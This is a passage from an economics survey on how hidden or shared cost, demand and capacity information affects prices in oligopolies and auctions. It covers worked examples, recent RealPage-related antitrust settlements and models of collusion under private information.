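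Most of the reversal comes from the known-signal price, which falls as the sellers' costs become more alike and the lower-cost seller loses its advantage. With fixed demand this is the only effect, because the hidden-signal price averages 2/3 for every weight while the known-signal price falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Even a slight common element then means that buyers pay more on average when signals are hidden. More elastic demand strengthens Hansen's effect and raises the threshold. If demand is (1 − p)², for example, the threshold is about 0.29, and it approaches 0.5 as demand becomes extremely elastic.

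The reversal can be large. With a common cost and linear demand, hiding the signals cuts consumer surplus from 0.146 to 0.085 and raises industry profit from zero to 0.049. Total surplus falls from 0.146 to 0.134 because sellers gain less than buyers lose. In the version published in 2024, Lagerlöf showed in a fairly general setting that hidden information softens competition once costs are sufficiently common, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on these formulas, although the exact threshold does.

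### When someone else publishes cost information

The comparisons so far have been all-or-nothing, but a regulator or market operator can often publish some cost information without revealing everything. Holmberg and Wolak (2018), in *Comparing auction designs where suppliers have uncertain costs and uncertain pivotal status*, studied this for two electricity producers. Each producer has a private signal about its cost and names one price for its whole capacity. The market operator has its own signal, such as an estimate of the gas price or of the value of water stored behind dams.

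In a pay-as-bid auction, publishing the operator's signal never raises buyers' expected payment and may lower it, provided that all the signals are affiliated and producers ask for more when the published signal is higher. The producer with the lower private signal wins either way, so publication affects only how much buyers pay. In the proof, publication strengthens the link between a producer's private signal and the price it expects to receive, which makes producers compete harder.

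For uniform-price auctions, Holmberg and Wolak could prove the result only by assuming that the producers' signals are independent of each other once the operator's signal is known. They also assumed that demand may turn out either above or below what one producer can supply. They expect the result to hold more widely.

They take their results as support for European rules that require electricity companies to publish plant-level output and disclose inside information, but the support is limited. Demand is fixed in their model, which removes the effect that made hidden costs good for buyers in Hansen's. The theorem therefore has little bearing on goods whose buyers respond to price and whose sellers have largely unrelated costs. A producer that the market can't do without can also always charge the price cap, which limits how much publication can reduce prices. Finally, the model covers a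 single auction, while companies that bid against each other every day might use published information to collude.

Some of the information the European rules cover, such as planned plant outages, is about capacity. The model assumes that producers have no private information about capacity, so the theorem doesn't apply to that kind of information.

### Who should know the capacities?

Fabra and Llobet reached nearly the opposite conclusion about capacity. They compared uniform-price auctions in which capacities are public, private, or unknown even to the sellers until they have set their prices. Expected prices are highest when capacities are public and lowest when nobody knows them. Fabra and Llobet warned that transparency in electricity markets could increase market power without making production more efficient.

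In the earlier example, buyers want 1 unit, costs are zero, the price cap is 0.50 and capacities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Buyers pay 0.50 a unit if capacities are public, about 0.355 if they are private and 0.30 if nobody knows them. The 0.30 comes from an equilibrium in which sellers choose their prices at random. A seller that charges the cap is always more expensive than its rival, so it sells only the 0.3 units that the rival leaves on average, and it earns 0.15. Every other price it might charge must earn the same, so the two sellers together earn 0.30 on the 1 unit they sell.

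The figure of 0.50 comes from the equilibrium described earlier, in which one seller bids low, the other bids the cap and both receive the cap. Public capacities help because they determine that the smaller seller should bid low. Over many auctions, each seller is the smaller one about half the time, so they share the profits equally.

The ranking depends on choosing this equilibrium. The same arrangement is possible when capacities are private, but Fabra and Llobet set it aside in that case. The two cases they compare therefore differ in both what sellers know and how well they coordinate. This may be realistic, since public capacities make coordination easier, but it means the higher price comes from coordination rather than from information as such.

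Holmberg and Wolak give another reason for caution. The arrangement would collapse if there were some chance that demand would be low enough for one seller to serve alone. The low bidder's offer would then sometimes set the price, so the low bidder would raise it to just below the cap, and the other seller would respond by undercutting it.

Public capacities also allow an equilibrium in which both sellers draw random prices between cost and the cap. Holmberg and Wolak give its average price for sellers of equal size. If one seller has 0.8 units and the other 0.6, each earns what it would get by charging the cap and serving the buyers its rival cannot supply: 0.20 for the larger and 0.10 for the smaller. Buyers then pay 0.30 a unit. Averaged over all possible capacities, they again pay 0.30, less than the 0.355 they pay when capacities are private, so the ranking of public and private capacities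 is reversed.

### The same test with posted prices

Pay-as-bid auctions, which resemble posted prices, are a cleaner test because they have no coordinated equilibrium. A seller that is paid its own offer price has no reason to keep that offer low when its rival bids the price cap. The comparison below is an original calculation, not a result from Fabra and Llobet.

When both capacities are known, the mixed equilibrium derived earlier applies. Write L for the larger capacity, S for the smaller and P for the cap. The larger seller earns P × (1 − S), the value of its leftover demand at the cap. The lowest price either seller charges is P × (1 − S)/L, and the smaller seller earns that price on all S units. Since buyers take exactly 1 unit, the average price they pay is the sum of the two profits:

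P × (1 − S) × (1 + S/L)

When sellers know each other's capacities, the average price is 0.35 for capacities of 0.8 and 0.6 and a cap of 0.50. Averaged over all pairs of capacities from 0.5 to 0.9, it is 0.333. When capacities are private, the average price is 0.351, so private information raises prices by about 5 per cent in this example. The table shows all the cases.

| What sellers know | Average price, uniform-price auction | Average price, pay-as-bid auction |
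|---|---|---|
| Both capacities, and the smaller seller bids low | 0.50 | No such equilibrium |
| Both capacities, and prices are random | 0.30 | 0.333 |
| Only their own capacity | 0.355 | 0.351 |
| Neither capacity | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Profits at different capacities help explain the pay-as-bid result. The largest possible seller expects to earn 0.216 if capacities are private but only 0.150 if they are public, because it can then do no better than serve leftover buyers at the cap. The smallest possible seller expects to earn 0.150 if capacities are private and 0.184 if they are public. In this example, privacy therefore helps large sellers more than it hurts small ones.

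Buyers also pay more with private capacities when capacities are uniformly distributed over other ranges. With capacities from 0.6 to 0.8, buyers pay 0.323 if capacities are private and 0.318 if they are public. With capacities from 0.5 to 1, they pay 0.308 if capacities are private and 0.297 if they are public. The gaps are small, and they might disappear or reverse under a distribution with a different shape.

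### More precise information about capacity

Sellers may also have better or worse estimates of each other's capacities. Narrowing the range of possible capacities improves these estimates, but it also makes the sellers more alike, and similar sellers compete harder. Fabra and Llobet instead gave the two sellers different ranges and moved those ranges apart. For example, one seller's capacity might lie between 0.6 and 0.9 and the other's between 0.5 and 0.8. The first seller then offers its output at cost if it has more than 0.8 units, and the second asks for the cap if it has less than 0.6. Prices rise as the overlap shrinks. Once the ranges no longer overlap, both sellers know which of them is larger, and the price is always at the cap.

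Fabra and Llobet conclude that more precise information about a rival weakens competition. Their argument again depends on the sellers coordinating on who bids low, because once the ranges separate, that is the only equilibrium without random prices. Moving the ranges apart also makes the sellers more unequal on average, so this method doesn't completely isolate the effect of information either.

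### Differentiated products

Hiding costs has little effect on average prices in the earlier examples with differentiated products. With linear demand and one hidden cost, each seller charges 120 on average, the same as when the cost is known. With logit demand and two possible costs for each seller, posted prices average about 1.570 if costs are hidden and 1.566 if they are known. A small price difference moves only a few buyers in these markets, so a seller loses little by misjudging its rival.

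The table lists the effect of hiding information in each case. The last column shows where the result comes from.

| Market | Average price when information is hidden instead of known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Same good, independent costs, fixed demand | The same | Revenue equivalence |
| Same good, independent costs, elastic demand | Lower | Hansen; Lagerlöf |
| As above, but one seller is usually cheaper | Lower, by a larger amount | Lagerlöf, numerical |
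| Same good, related costs, fixed demand | Higher | Lagerlöf |
| Same good, related costs, two sellers, linear demand | Lower if the weight on the rival's signal is below about 0.215, higher if it is above | Lagerlöf |
| Affiliated cost signals, fixed demand, pay-as-bid, operator's signal withheld | Higher or the same | Holmberg and Wolak |
| Differentiated products, independent costs | Almost the same | Two worked examples |
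| Unknown capacities, uniform-price auction, coordination only when capacities are public | Lower | Fabra and Llobet |
| Unknown capacities, uniform-price auction, random prices when capacities are public | Higher | One worked example |
| Unknown capacities, pay-as-bid auction | Slightly higher | Three worked examples |

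## Would sellers choose to share what they know?

Sellers can choose what to share with each other, for example by reporting figures to a trade association. Economists usually model this decision in three stages. Each seller first commits to a disclosure rule, such as always or never publishing its cost. Each seller then learns its own type, which is drawn at random, and the rules determine what its rivals learn. Finally, all sellers set their prices at the same time. Because sellers choose their rules before they know their types, the choice reveals nothing about those types, and each seller only compares its average profits under each rule.

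### Disclosing a cost

This example uses the earlier market, in which A sells 120 − a + b/2 units and B's demand has the same form, but each seller's cost is now 30 or 90 with equal probability, independently of the other's. If neither discloses its cost, A charges 120 on average, and B again charges 105 or 135, depending on its cost, and earns 3,825 on average.

Suppose B commits to disclosing its cost. If the cost is low, A expects a low price from B and cuts its average price from 120 to 116. If the cost is high, A raises its average price to 124. B gains half a sale for each 1 that A adds to its price, so B loses two sales when its cost is low and gains two when its cost is high. But each sale earns B 75 when its cost is low and 45 when it is high. Once B has adjusted its own price, disclosure lowers its profit by 149 in the first case and raises it by 91 in the second, so its average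 profit falls by 29.

| B's average profit | A conceals | A discloses |
|---|---|---|
| B conceals | 3,825 | 3,841 |
| B discloses | 3,796 | 3,812 |

B does better to conceal its cost whether or not A shares its own, so concealing is a dominant strategy. Gal-Or (1986) proved this in *Information transmission* for two price-setting sellers. Agreeing to exchange costs wouldn't help B either, because learning A's cost is worth only 16 to B, less than B would lose by revealing its own.

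### Costs or demand, prices or quantities

Now suppose both costs are known to be 60, but the 120 in the demand formula is replaced by either 90 or 150, and only B knows which. If B discloses high demand, A raises its price from 120 to 140, just when B's sales are most profitable. If B discloses low demand, A cuts its price to 100, but this hurts B less because its sales are less profitable. Disclosure raises B's average profit from 3,825 to 4,000.

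The answers reverse if sellers choose quantities. Suppose each seller's price is 210 minus its own quantity and half its rival's, and that when demand is uncertain, the 210 is replaced by either 180 or 240. A rival that learns B has a low cost expects B to produce a lot, so it cuts its own output. A rival that learns demand is high produces more. In the table, good news means a low cost or high demand.

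| B's secret | Sellers choose | A's average response to good news | B's average profit if it conceals | If it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own cost | Prices | Cuts price from 120 to 116 | 3,825 | 3,796 |
| Demand | Prices | Raises price from 120 to 140 | 3,825 | 4,000 |
| Its own cost | Quantities | Cuts output from 60 to 56 | 3,825 | 3,856 |
| Demand | Quantities | Raises output from 60 to 72 | 3,825 | 3,744 |

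Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, proved the demand results for two sellers who each have private information about demand. The results reverse if the goods are complements, so that a price cut by one seller helps the other. He also found that better information about demand always benefits the sellers but reduces total surplus when they set prices. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, showed that quantity-setting sellers, however many there are, will reveal facts specific to themselves and conceal what they know about a common unknown.

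In the example, a price setter that discloses its cost loses less than 1 per cent of its profit. A modest outside benefit, such as reassuring a lender, could outweigh that loss. Disclosing demand raises profit by almost 5 per cent.

### Raith's general model and Jin's correction

By the 1990s the literature looked like a list of special cases. Raith (1996) built one model that covered nearly all of them. In *Information sharing in oligopoly*, Currarini and Feri explain the model's results through two effects. First, rivals may learn about their own profits from what a seller discloses, as they would from a demand forecast. This helps the discloser if sellers match each other's moves, as price setters do, and hurts the discloser if sellers offset each other's moves, as quantity setters do. Second, rivals may learn about the discloser's profits, which in their account always helps the discloser.

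Price setters with private costs are an exception to this second rule. B's cost determines how much B earns on each sale it gains when A raises its price, but the profit formula in Currarini and Feri's survey leaves this out, so their statement that sellers with independent types always disclose doesn't cover the first row of the table.

Raith did analyse this case, and concluded that Gal-Or's result for two sellers does not extend to larger markets. That conclusion came from an algebraic error, which Jin (2000), in *A Comment on "A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly"*, corrected in two pages. Concealing costs is dominant however many sellers there are. Hornig and Stadler, in *No Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, reached the same result independently and derived the profits. Suppose there are n sellers. Each loses β sales when it raises its own price by 1 and gains γ sales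 when one rival does so, and V is the variance of each seller's cost. Their profit formula implies that a seller who knows its own cost exactly and discloses it loses, on average,

V × (n − 1)βγ² × [4β(2β + γ) − (n − 1)γ(4β + 3γ)] / {4(2β + γ)² × [2β − (n − 1)γ]²}

Only the first square bracket could make this expression negative. It stays positive because a seller's own price affects its sales more than all its rivals' prices together, so (n − 1)γ is less than β. With the numbers above (V = 900, β = 1, γ = 0.5) and one rival, the loss is 29. Spreading the same total influence over more rivals shrinks the loss, to about 16 with two rivals and about 4 with ten, but never turns it into a gain.

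*On the robustness of concealing cost information in oligopoly* (Hornig and Stadler, 2006) extended the result to complements. Lagerlöf points out that the mistaken version persisted in Vives's 1999 survey of the field.

### Exchanging information

In the model so far, a seller receives whatever its rivals disclose even if it discloses nothing. Currarini and Feri contrast this with a contractual model, in which a seller that withholds its data also loses access to everyone else's. The contractual rule makes no difference for price setters with private costs, because Hornig and Stadler's formula implies that a full exchange would leave every seller worse off.

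When sellers set quantities and each has its own estimate of demand, none would disclose its estimate alone, but all may gain from a binding agreement to exchange estimates if their products are different enough. A rival's output must affect a seller's price less than 2/(n + 1) times as much as the seller's own output does, where n is the number of sellers. In the example the ratio is one half, so two sellers would gain but three would not.

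With identical goods, the ratio is 1 and the condition never holds. This agrees with *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing* (Clarke, 1983), which found that all the firms in an industry never have a mutual incentive to share information unless they may then cooperate on strategy. If so, an exchange of data would be evidence of collusion. That inference is unsafe for price setters, because they can gain from sharing demand data while still competing.

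### Disclosing a capacity

Fabra and Llobet reached a different conclusion about capacity, arguing that a seller in a uniform-price auction would gain from revealing its own capacity, even without getting anything in return. In their earlier example, each seller earns about 0.178 on average if capacities are private and 0.25 if both are public.

The gain comes from the coordinated bidding described earlier, in which both sellers receive the price cap. If they set random prices instead, each earns only 0.15 when capacities are public, so they would rather keep their capacities secret. In the pay-as-bid auction, where this coordination is impossible, each earns about 0.176 with private capacities and 0.167 with public ones. Sellers who post prices therefore have much less reason to share their capacities than Fabra and Llobet's result suggests, at least if they compete only once.

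### Deciding after types are known

Commitment is a strong assumption, because a seller that planned to keep its cost secret may change its mind once it learns the cost. Suppose B can prove its cost with invoices and decides whether to do so after learning it. A high-cost B will show the invoices, because A will then charge 124 instead of 120. A should therefore conclude that a silent B has a low cost, and charge 116. A learns B's cost either way, so B's average profit is 3,796 instead of the 3,825 it could earn by committing to silence.

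The same reasoning works with many possible costs. The highest-cost seller discloses, then the next highest has a reason to separate itself from those still silent, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. Among sellers that set quantities, it starts with the lowest-cost seller, because they want to look like low-cost producers. Currarini and Feri trace the argument to Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), and add that it may fail when rivals aren't sure the seller knows its own cost, as Jansen showed in 2005. For example, if there is an even chance that B hasn't yet worked out its cost, silence is weaker evidence of a low cost. A silent B's expected cost is then 50, and A charges about 118.70.

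Unravelling also requires that sellers can prove what they want their rivals to believe. A seller with limited capacity usually wants its rival to think its capacity is small, because the rival then expects more leftover buyers and charges more. A hotel can prove that it has at least 30 empty rooms by showing them, but it would struggle to prove that it has only 30.

### Statements that nobody can check

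If B can state its cost but can't prove it, it will always say the cost is high. A low-cost B would earn 5,776 instead of 5,625 if A believed this, so A ignores the claim. Demand forecasts have the same problem, because B wants A to expect high demand whatever the truth is. The sharing that Vives predicts therefore needs verification as well as commitment. Hornig and Stadler rule out lying by assuming that sellers can add noise to their reports but can't bias them.

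Sellers' statements can sometimes be informative even when rivals can't verify them. In *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2014) identify conditions under which two firms that choose quantities can't convey anything about their costs by talking. They show that talking may convey some information when those conditions fail. Past prices can also reveal costs, but only when sellers compete again.

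### Shared pricing software

A shared pricing program can solve both problems without any seller showing its data to another. The best-known case is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products collected applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy figures directly from landlords' property management software. RealPage used this data to train models that predict, for instance, how likely a prospective tenant is to apply. The products also used competitors' non-public data to calculate a landlord's recommended rent, without giving the landlord those competitors' records.

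A pricing program can pass on one landlord's information to another through its recommendations alone. If B's data show that demand is high, and the program therefore recommends that A charge 140, A acts just as it would if B had disclosed the demand. Landlords also sign up before they know next month's applications or vacancies, so they in effect commit to sharing that information in advance. A landlord would also find it harder to mislead a program that reads leases directly from its records than a competitor on the telephone.

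The contractual model fits best, because landlords supplied data under the same licences that gave them recommendations based on everyone's data. Much of the data concerned demand, so by Vives's result, landlords who set their own rents could gain from pooling it without agreeing on any rent. Vacancy data is closer to data on capacities, and the gain from pooling it is doubtful because posted rents resemble pay-as-bid offers. Landlords' costs, which price setters most want to hide, are not among the data the department lists.

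An information-sharing program can be worth joining even if it includes only some sellers. Currarini and Feri found that pairs of firms that choose quantities may share demand data, even when their goods are identical, if the firms' estimates tend to err in the same direction. Sharing then tells the pair something about what outsiders will do without revealing anything to those outsiders.

All these models assume that each client ends up with the price that is best for itself. In the demand example, prices average 120 with or without pooling, because 100 and 140 average 120. A program that maximised the sellers' joint profit would charge 150 on average, which would be collusion through a common agent and couldn't be explained by information sharing alone. The Justice Department alleged elements of both information sharing and collusion, including "guardrails" that overrode the models and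 tended to push rents above competitive levels. Both explanations predict higher profits among clients, so higher profits can't be used to distinguish between them.

### The law in late 2026

The department's proposed settlement with RealPage, filed in November 2025, generally bars the software from using competitors' non-public data when it calculates a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. The settlement also bars its existing models from distinguishing areas smaller than a state. A program can still learn from old data how renters respond to prices, but it can learn little about a rival's current type.

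The department defended these terms in the Federal Register's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026). The court had apparently not entered the judgment by July 2026, although RealPage had agreed to follow it in the meantime. That month the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a property manager, went further in one respect. It would bar Willow Bridge's own software from pooling non-public data from buildings with different owners, even if Willow Bridge manages them all. The software could still use publicly advertised rents. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) for another manager, Pinnacle, proposed similar limits in September.

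States are pursuing their own claims. In June a federal judge approved a $7 million settlement between the landlord LivCor and nine state attorneys general, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) covers property data even in aggregated form, so LivCor can't avoid its terms by averaging competitors' figures. California and New York passed laws on shared pricing algorithms in 2025, though New York's applies only to rental housing. In a separate class action, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million to renters, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

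These settlements bind the companies that signed them, but they don't establish that pooling data is illegal in itself. The Willow Bridge proposal states that it involves no trial or ruling on any issue of fact or law. The District of Columbia's case against RealPage and several landlords could produce such a ruling, but the judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

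## What changes when the same sellers meet repeatedly?

When sellers will meet again, a seller's price today gives its rivals evidence about its cost or stock, so the seller has to consider what they will conclude. Repeated meetings also let sellers reward or punish each other for past behaviour, which can support much higher prices than any one-shot model allows.

### Charging more to seem expensive

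A seller of differentiated products wants its rival to think the seller's cost is high, so that the rival charges more. When sellers meet twice, each can try to create this belief by raising its first price. Mailath analysed this motive in 1989 for sellers who know their own costs. *Information Acquisition, signaling and learning in duopoly* (Jeitschko, Liu and Wang, 2018) extended the analysis to sellers who must first learn their own costs.

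Suppose A and B meet twice in the earlier market, where A sells 120 − a + b/2 units. Each seller's cost stays the same in both periods and comes from a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Each knows only its own cost. If they met only once, a seller with cost c would charge 90 + c/2, or 120 at the average cost. With two meetings, Jeitschko and colleagues' formula gives a first-period price of

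97.7 + 0.467c

A seller with a cost of 60 therefore charges 125.71 in the first period instead of 120. If it charged 1 more than 125.71, its rival would overestimate its cost by 2.14 and charge 0.29 more in the second period. The seller would then make 0.14 extra sales at a margin of 60, which would add 8.57 to its second-period profit. It would also lose 8.57 in first-period profit, so it has no reason to raise its price further.

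In equilibrium, inflated prices don't mislead either seller, because each knows the other's pricing rule and can work out its cost from its price. But a seller would still lose money by not inflating its own price. If it charged 121.43, the best price for the first period alone, it would earn 18 more in that period but 37 less in the next, because its rival would think its cost was about 51. The sellers benefit when both inflate their prices. A seller with the average cost then earns 3,755 in the first period instead of 3,600.

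The standard deviation of costs doesn't appear in the pricing formula, so small differences in cost raise prices as much as large ones do. This result depends on costs following a bell curve, which has no lowest value. If there were a lowest possible cost, a seller with that cost could not appear to have a lower one, so it would have no reason to inflate its price.

In *Dynamic Oligopoly Pricing with Asymmetric Information*, Sweeting, Tao and Yao (2024) found that when sellers meet many times and their costs change gradually, prices can be well above what they would be if the sellers met once and knew each other's costs. This can happen even if costs vary only a little. Calibrated to the American beer industry, their model can explain why prices rose after the MillerCoors joint venture of 2008 without assuming that the brewers changed how they behaved. An economist who ignored signalling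 could easily mistake such a rise for collusion.

The effect reverses when sellers choose quantities. *Output Signaling in Oligopoly* (Sweeting, Tao and Wang, 2024) shows that they produce more, which lowers the price, because they want to appear to have low costs. Signalling may also fade. *Dynamic Oligopoly with Incomplete Information* (Bonatti, Cisternas and Toikka, 2015) studies quantity-setting firms that see only a market price affected by random changes in demand. Given enough time, their output approaches what it would be if all costs were known, although each firm learns only the average cost of its competitors.

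### Learning one's own cost

In Jeitschko and colleagues' model, a seller starts with only an estimate of its own cost and can pay to make the estimate more accurate. The first period's results then reveal the cost exactly. In the example, a seller that starts out knowing its exact cost instead of only the average gains about 25 in the first period, because it can set a better price. It loses about 3 in the second, because its rival can infer more from its first price. Price setters conceal their costs to avoid this same loss.

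The seller's net gain is about 22, its rival gains about 2 and buyers gain about 20, so the information is worth twice as much to everyone together as to the seller that pays for it. Jeitschko and colleagues' formulas give the same ratio however closely the products compete, so sellers invest too little in learning their costs.

A trade association could remove the motive for signalling by collecting the sellers' estimates and publishing them after the sellers set their first prices. The average first price would fall from 125.71 to 120, and sellers would invest slightly more in information. In the model, buyers always gain from this policy, but sellers gain only if costs are very uncertain, and in this example they would lose.

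### Stock that has to sell before a deadline

Airlines and hotels compete repeatedly to sell stock that becomes worthless after a certain date. *Dynamic Pricing with Uncertain Capacities*, a 2021 discussion paper, models this with two sellers and two periods. One buyer, willing to pay up to 1, arrives in each period and either buys from the cheaper seller or leaves. Each seller starts with one unit with probability α and two otherwise, and knows only its own stock. Units cost nothing to supply. After the first period, both sellers know the prices and who made the sale.

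If both stocks were known, sellers would often get the full price. Two sellers with one unit each would both charge 1. If one had a single unit and the other had two, the seller with two would let its rival sell out at 1 and then charge the second buyer 1. It wouldn't undercut its rival, because both would then have stock left and the second price would fall to zero. The price would be zero for both sales only if both sellers started with two units. Each seller would earn α(2 − α) on average.

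This arrangement fails when stocks are private. A seller with two units would pretend to have one, hoping to sell at a price of 1 now and undercut its unsuspecting rival later. In the equilibrium that is best for the sellers, both charge α in the first period whatever their stock, so neither learns the other's stock from its price.

To see why the price is α, suppose α is 0.5. A seller that misses the first sale knows there is an even chance that its rival has sold out. It can expect to earn 0.5 by charging the second buyer 1, so a seller with one unit won't accept less than 0.5 for it in the first period. If both sellers charged more than 0.5, a seller with one unit would gain by undercutting slightly. A seller with two units doesn't undercut 0.5, because its rival would conclude that it had another unit left and would compete harder for the second buyer.

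The second period then works like Rasmusen's model of absent sellers, because the seller that made the first sale may have nothing left. Both sellers draw prices between 0.5 and 1, and the one that hasn't sold charges exactly 1 with probability 0.5.

| Chance that a seller has only one unit | First price, stock hidden | Average second price, stock hidden | Average price over both periods, stock hidden | Average price over both periods, stock known |
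|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Each seller's expected profit equals the average price over both periods, because the two sellers always supply two units between them. Hidden stock lowers this profit to α(3 − α)/2, a fall of up to a quarter when one-unit sellers are rare. On average, the first buyer pays less than when stock is known, and the second pays the same.

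Sellers could also use random first prices that partly reveal their stock. A low first price then suggests that the seller has two units, because a seller with one unit is less eager to sell early. These equilibria are worse for the sellers because a seller with two units is more likely to make the first sale and still be competing in the second period. When α is 0.2, the sellers' combined profit falls from 0.56 to as little as 0.47.

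In the equilibrium that is best for sellers, prices tend to rise and vary more as the deadline approaches, which fits two patterns that Janssen, Garcia and Shopova cite from earlier studies. Later prices vary most when α is intermediate. They are all near 1 if almost every seller has one unit, and nearly all close to zero if almost every seller has two. The model also predicts that when early prices vary, a higher early price leads to higher later prices. Nobody appeared to have tested this prediction at the time.

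### What makes hidden stock cheaper for buyers?

The comparison depends on which equilibrium sellers play when stock is known. When one seller has a single unit and the other has two, for any price x between 0 and 1 there is also an equilibrium in which the first unit sells at x. The seller with two units charges just above x, so the other can't raise its price without losing the sale. Janssen, Garcia and Shopova set these equilibria aside because the seller with two units plays a weakly dominated strategy, in which it risks winning a sale it doesn't want. If sellers played them, a short calculation shows that average prices would be lower with known stock whenever x was below 0.5, whatever the value of α. Part of the harm to buyers comes from sellers using the information to coordinate, as in Fabra and Llobet's results on public capacities.

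The set-up also makes coordination unusually easy. There are two sellers, they know how many buyers will come, and a seller with one unit leaves the market for good once it sells. With a third seller or uncertain demand, letting a rival sell first would be riskier. The model also assumes that buyers never wait for a better price, but this assumption matters less because prices rise on average in the sellers' best equilibrium. That equilibrium still holds if sellers can't see each other's first prices.

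Unlike posted-price sellers who compete only once, these sellers would gain a lot from disclosing their stock, and even more if only one of them did so. Suppose α is 0.5 and one seller commits to publishing its stock. It earns 0.75, the same as when both stocks are known, but its rival, which doesn't publish, earns 0.875. If the publishing seller has two units, it lets its rival sell first, because the rival might then be sold out. A rival with two undisclosed units sells one and can still compete for the second buyer. Buyers pay more than they would if both stocks were known.

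Spying has different effects because nobody can see it. Two sellers may each find out that the other has stock left and still charge more than cost, because neither is sure that the other knows. The price falls to cost only if both stocks are common knowledge. If spying is cheap, there is an equilibrium in which sellers spy on each other and buyers pay less than they would without spying.

### Why a cartel may ignore costs

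Sellers who meet indefinitely can try to collude. If they knew each other's costs, they would let the seller with the lowest cost supply every buyer at the monopoly price. But if costs are private, each seller would claim to have the lowest cost.

*Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2004) works out how much this problem costs a cartel. Suppose two sellers each draw a new cost between 0 and 1 every period, with all costs equally likely. Buyers want 1 unit in total and will pay up to 1 for it. Everyone sees the prices. The paper considers schemes that treat the sellers alike in the future, so a price war hurts both equally.

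Let M(c) be the share of sales that a seller with cost c expects, and U(c) its expected profit after subtracting the cost of any price war its price may cause. A seller with a slightly lower cost could copy its price and earn the same profit, plus the cost saving on each sale. For no seller to gain by copying another, profits must therefore satisfy

U(c) = U(1) + ∫ M(x) dx, taken from c to 1

If the lowest-cost seller always makes the sale, M(x) is 1 − x. A seller with a cost of 1 never sells, so U(1) is at most zero. U(c) is then at most (1 − c)²/2, which averages 1/6, the same as the profit when sellers compete only once. The cartel can set higher prices, but it must start price wars after low prices to stop high-cost sellers from posing as low-cost ones, and these wars use up the gain.

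Suppose both sellers always charge 1 and split the market. Then M(x) is 1/2 for every cost x, and nobody can gain by copying another seller because all the prices are the same. U(c) is (1 − c)/2, which averages 1/4.

| Seller's cost | Profit if costs are known and the cheapest sells at 1 | Profit if costs are private and the cheapest sells | Profit if costs are private and both always charge 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
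| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.125 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The fixed price wastes money because the higher-cost seller supplies half the market. But when costs are private, no seller does worse under it than under the scheme that always gives the sale to the lowest-cost seller.

A compromise does no better in this example. Suppose sellers with costs below 0.5 may charge a lower price. That price can be at most 0.67, or sellers with costs just above 0.5 would charge it too. The discount reduces average profit to 0.19.

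Athey and colleagues proved that a single fixed price is the best symmetric scheme for patient sellers if F(c)/f(c), the ratio of the distribution of costs to its density, never falls as cost rises. The uniform distribution and the bell curve satisfy this condition. A fixed price is also best if buyers will pay far more than the highest cost. Athey and colleagues cite a European cartel of cartonboard producers that kept market shares stable and changed its price only every six months.

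The fixed price must also leave sellers with no incentive for ordinary cheating. In the example, a seller with a cost of 0 could undercut slightly and earn 1 instead of 0.5. If its rival then went back to one-shot pricing for good, the seller would lose 1/4 − 1/6, or 1/12, in every later period. Cheating is unprofitable if profit next period is worth at least 6/7 of the same profit today. If sellers are less patient, the best scheme may let a seller with a very low cost cut its price without punishment.

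When demand responds to price, a fixed price is still best if demand is inelastic enough. Otherwise, varying the price may be worthwhile, because a low-cost seller gains more from the extra sales that a lower price brings.

Rigid prices can have other causes. Hanazono and Yang (2007), in *Collusion, Fluctuating Demand, and Price Rigidity*, found that colluding sellers also keep prices fixed if their private information about changing demand is inaccurate. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (2026), an intermediary such as a shared pricing algorithm observes demand or costs. It maximises the sellers' profits by telling them the exact level up to a threshold and, beyond it, only that the threshold has been passed. This makes prices rigid, and sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge.

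### Paying for lost sales with later sales

A cartel can do better if it keeps track of who gave up which sale. In *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (2001), Athey and Bagwell studied schemes in which a seller that admits to a high cost loses the current sale but gets a larger share of later ones.

In the earlier market, two sellers each have a cost of 30 or 90, and a buyer will pay up to 120. Suppose each seller draws a new cost every period, with even odds. When they compete only once, each earns 15 on average. If both always charge 120, each earns 30. If the lower-cost seller always supplies the buyer at 120 and they share the sale when their costs are equal, each earns 37.50.

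To get this last result, the sellers must report their costs truthfully. A high-cost seller that claims to have a low cost wins half a sale more on average, whichever cost its rival reports. At a margin of 30, this adds 15 to its profit. A low-cost seller that claims to have a high cost loses half a sale on average, which at a margin of 90 reduces its profit by 45. Both will report truthfully if a seller that gives up a sale is owed a favour worth between 15 and 45 by the seller that took it.

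The favour can be a larger share of the sales in later periods when both sellers report the same cost. Changing their shares then wastes nothing, because either can supply the buyer equally cheaply. In any one period, getting all of such a sale instead of half is worth 15 on average. A favour that covered only the next period would therefore be slightly too small after discounting, so the cartel has to spread it over several periods. Athey and Bagwell proved that when there is a limited number of possible costs, sufficiently patient sellers can earn as much as if their costs were known. If costs could take any value, the sellers would almost never have equal costs, and repaying a favour would usually mean giving up some efficiency.

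These schemes need more organisation than a fixed price. In the 2001 model, sellers announce their costs and propose market shares before they set prices, and they must be able to see who made each sale. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico suggest that fixed prices may suit informal or tacit collusion, while favours suit a few well-organised conspirators who communicate openly.

### When costs last

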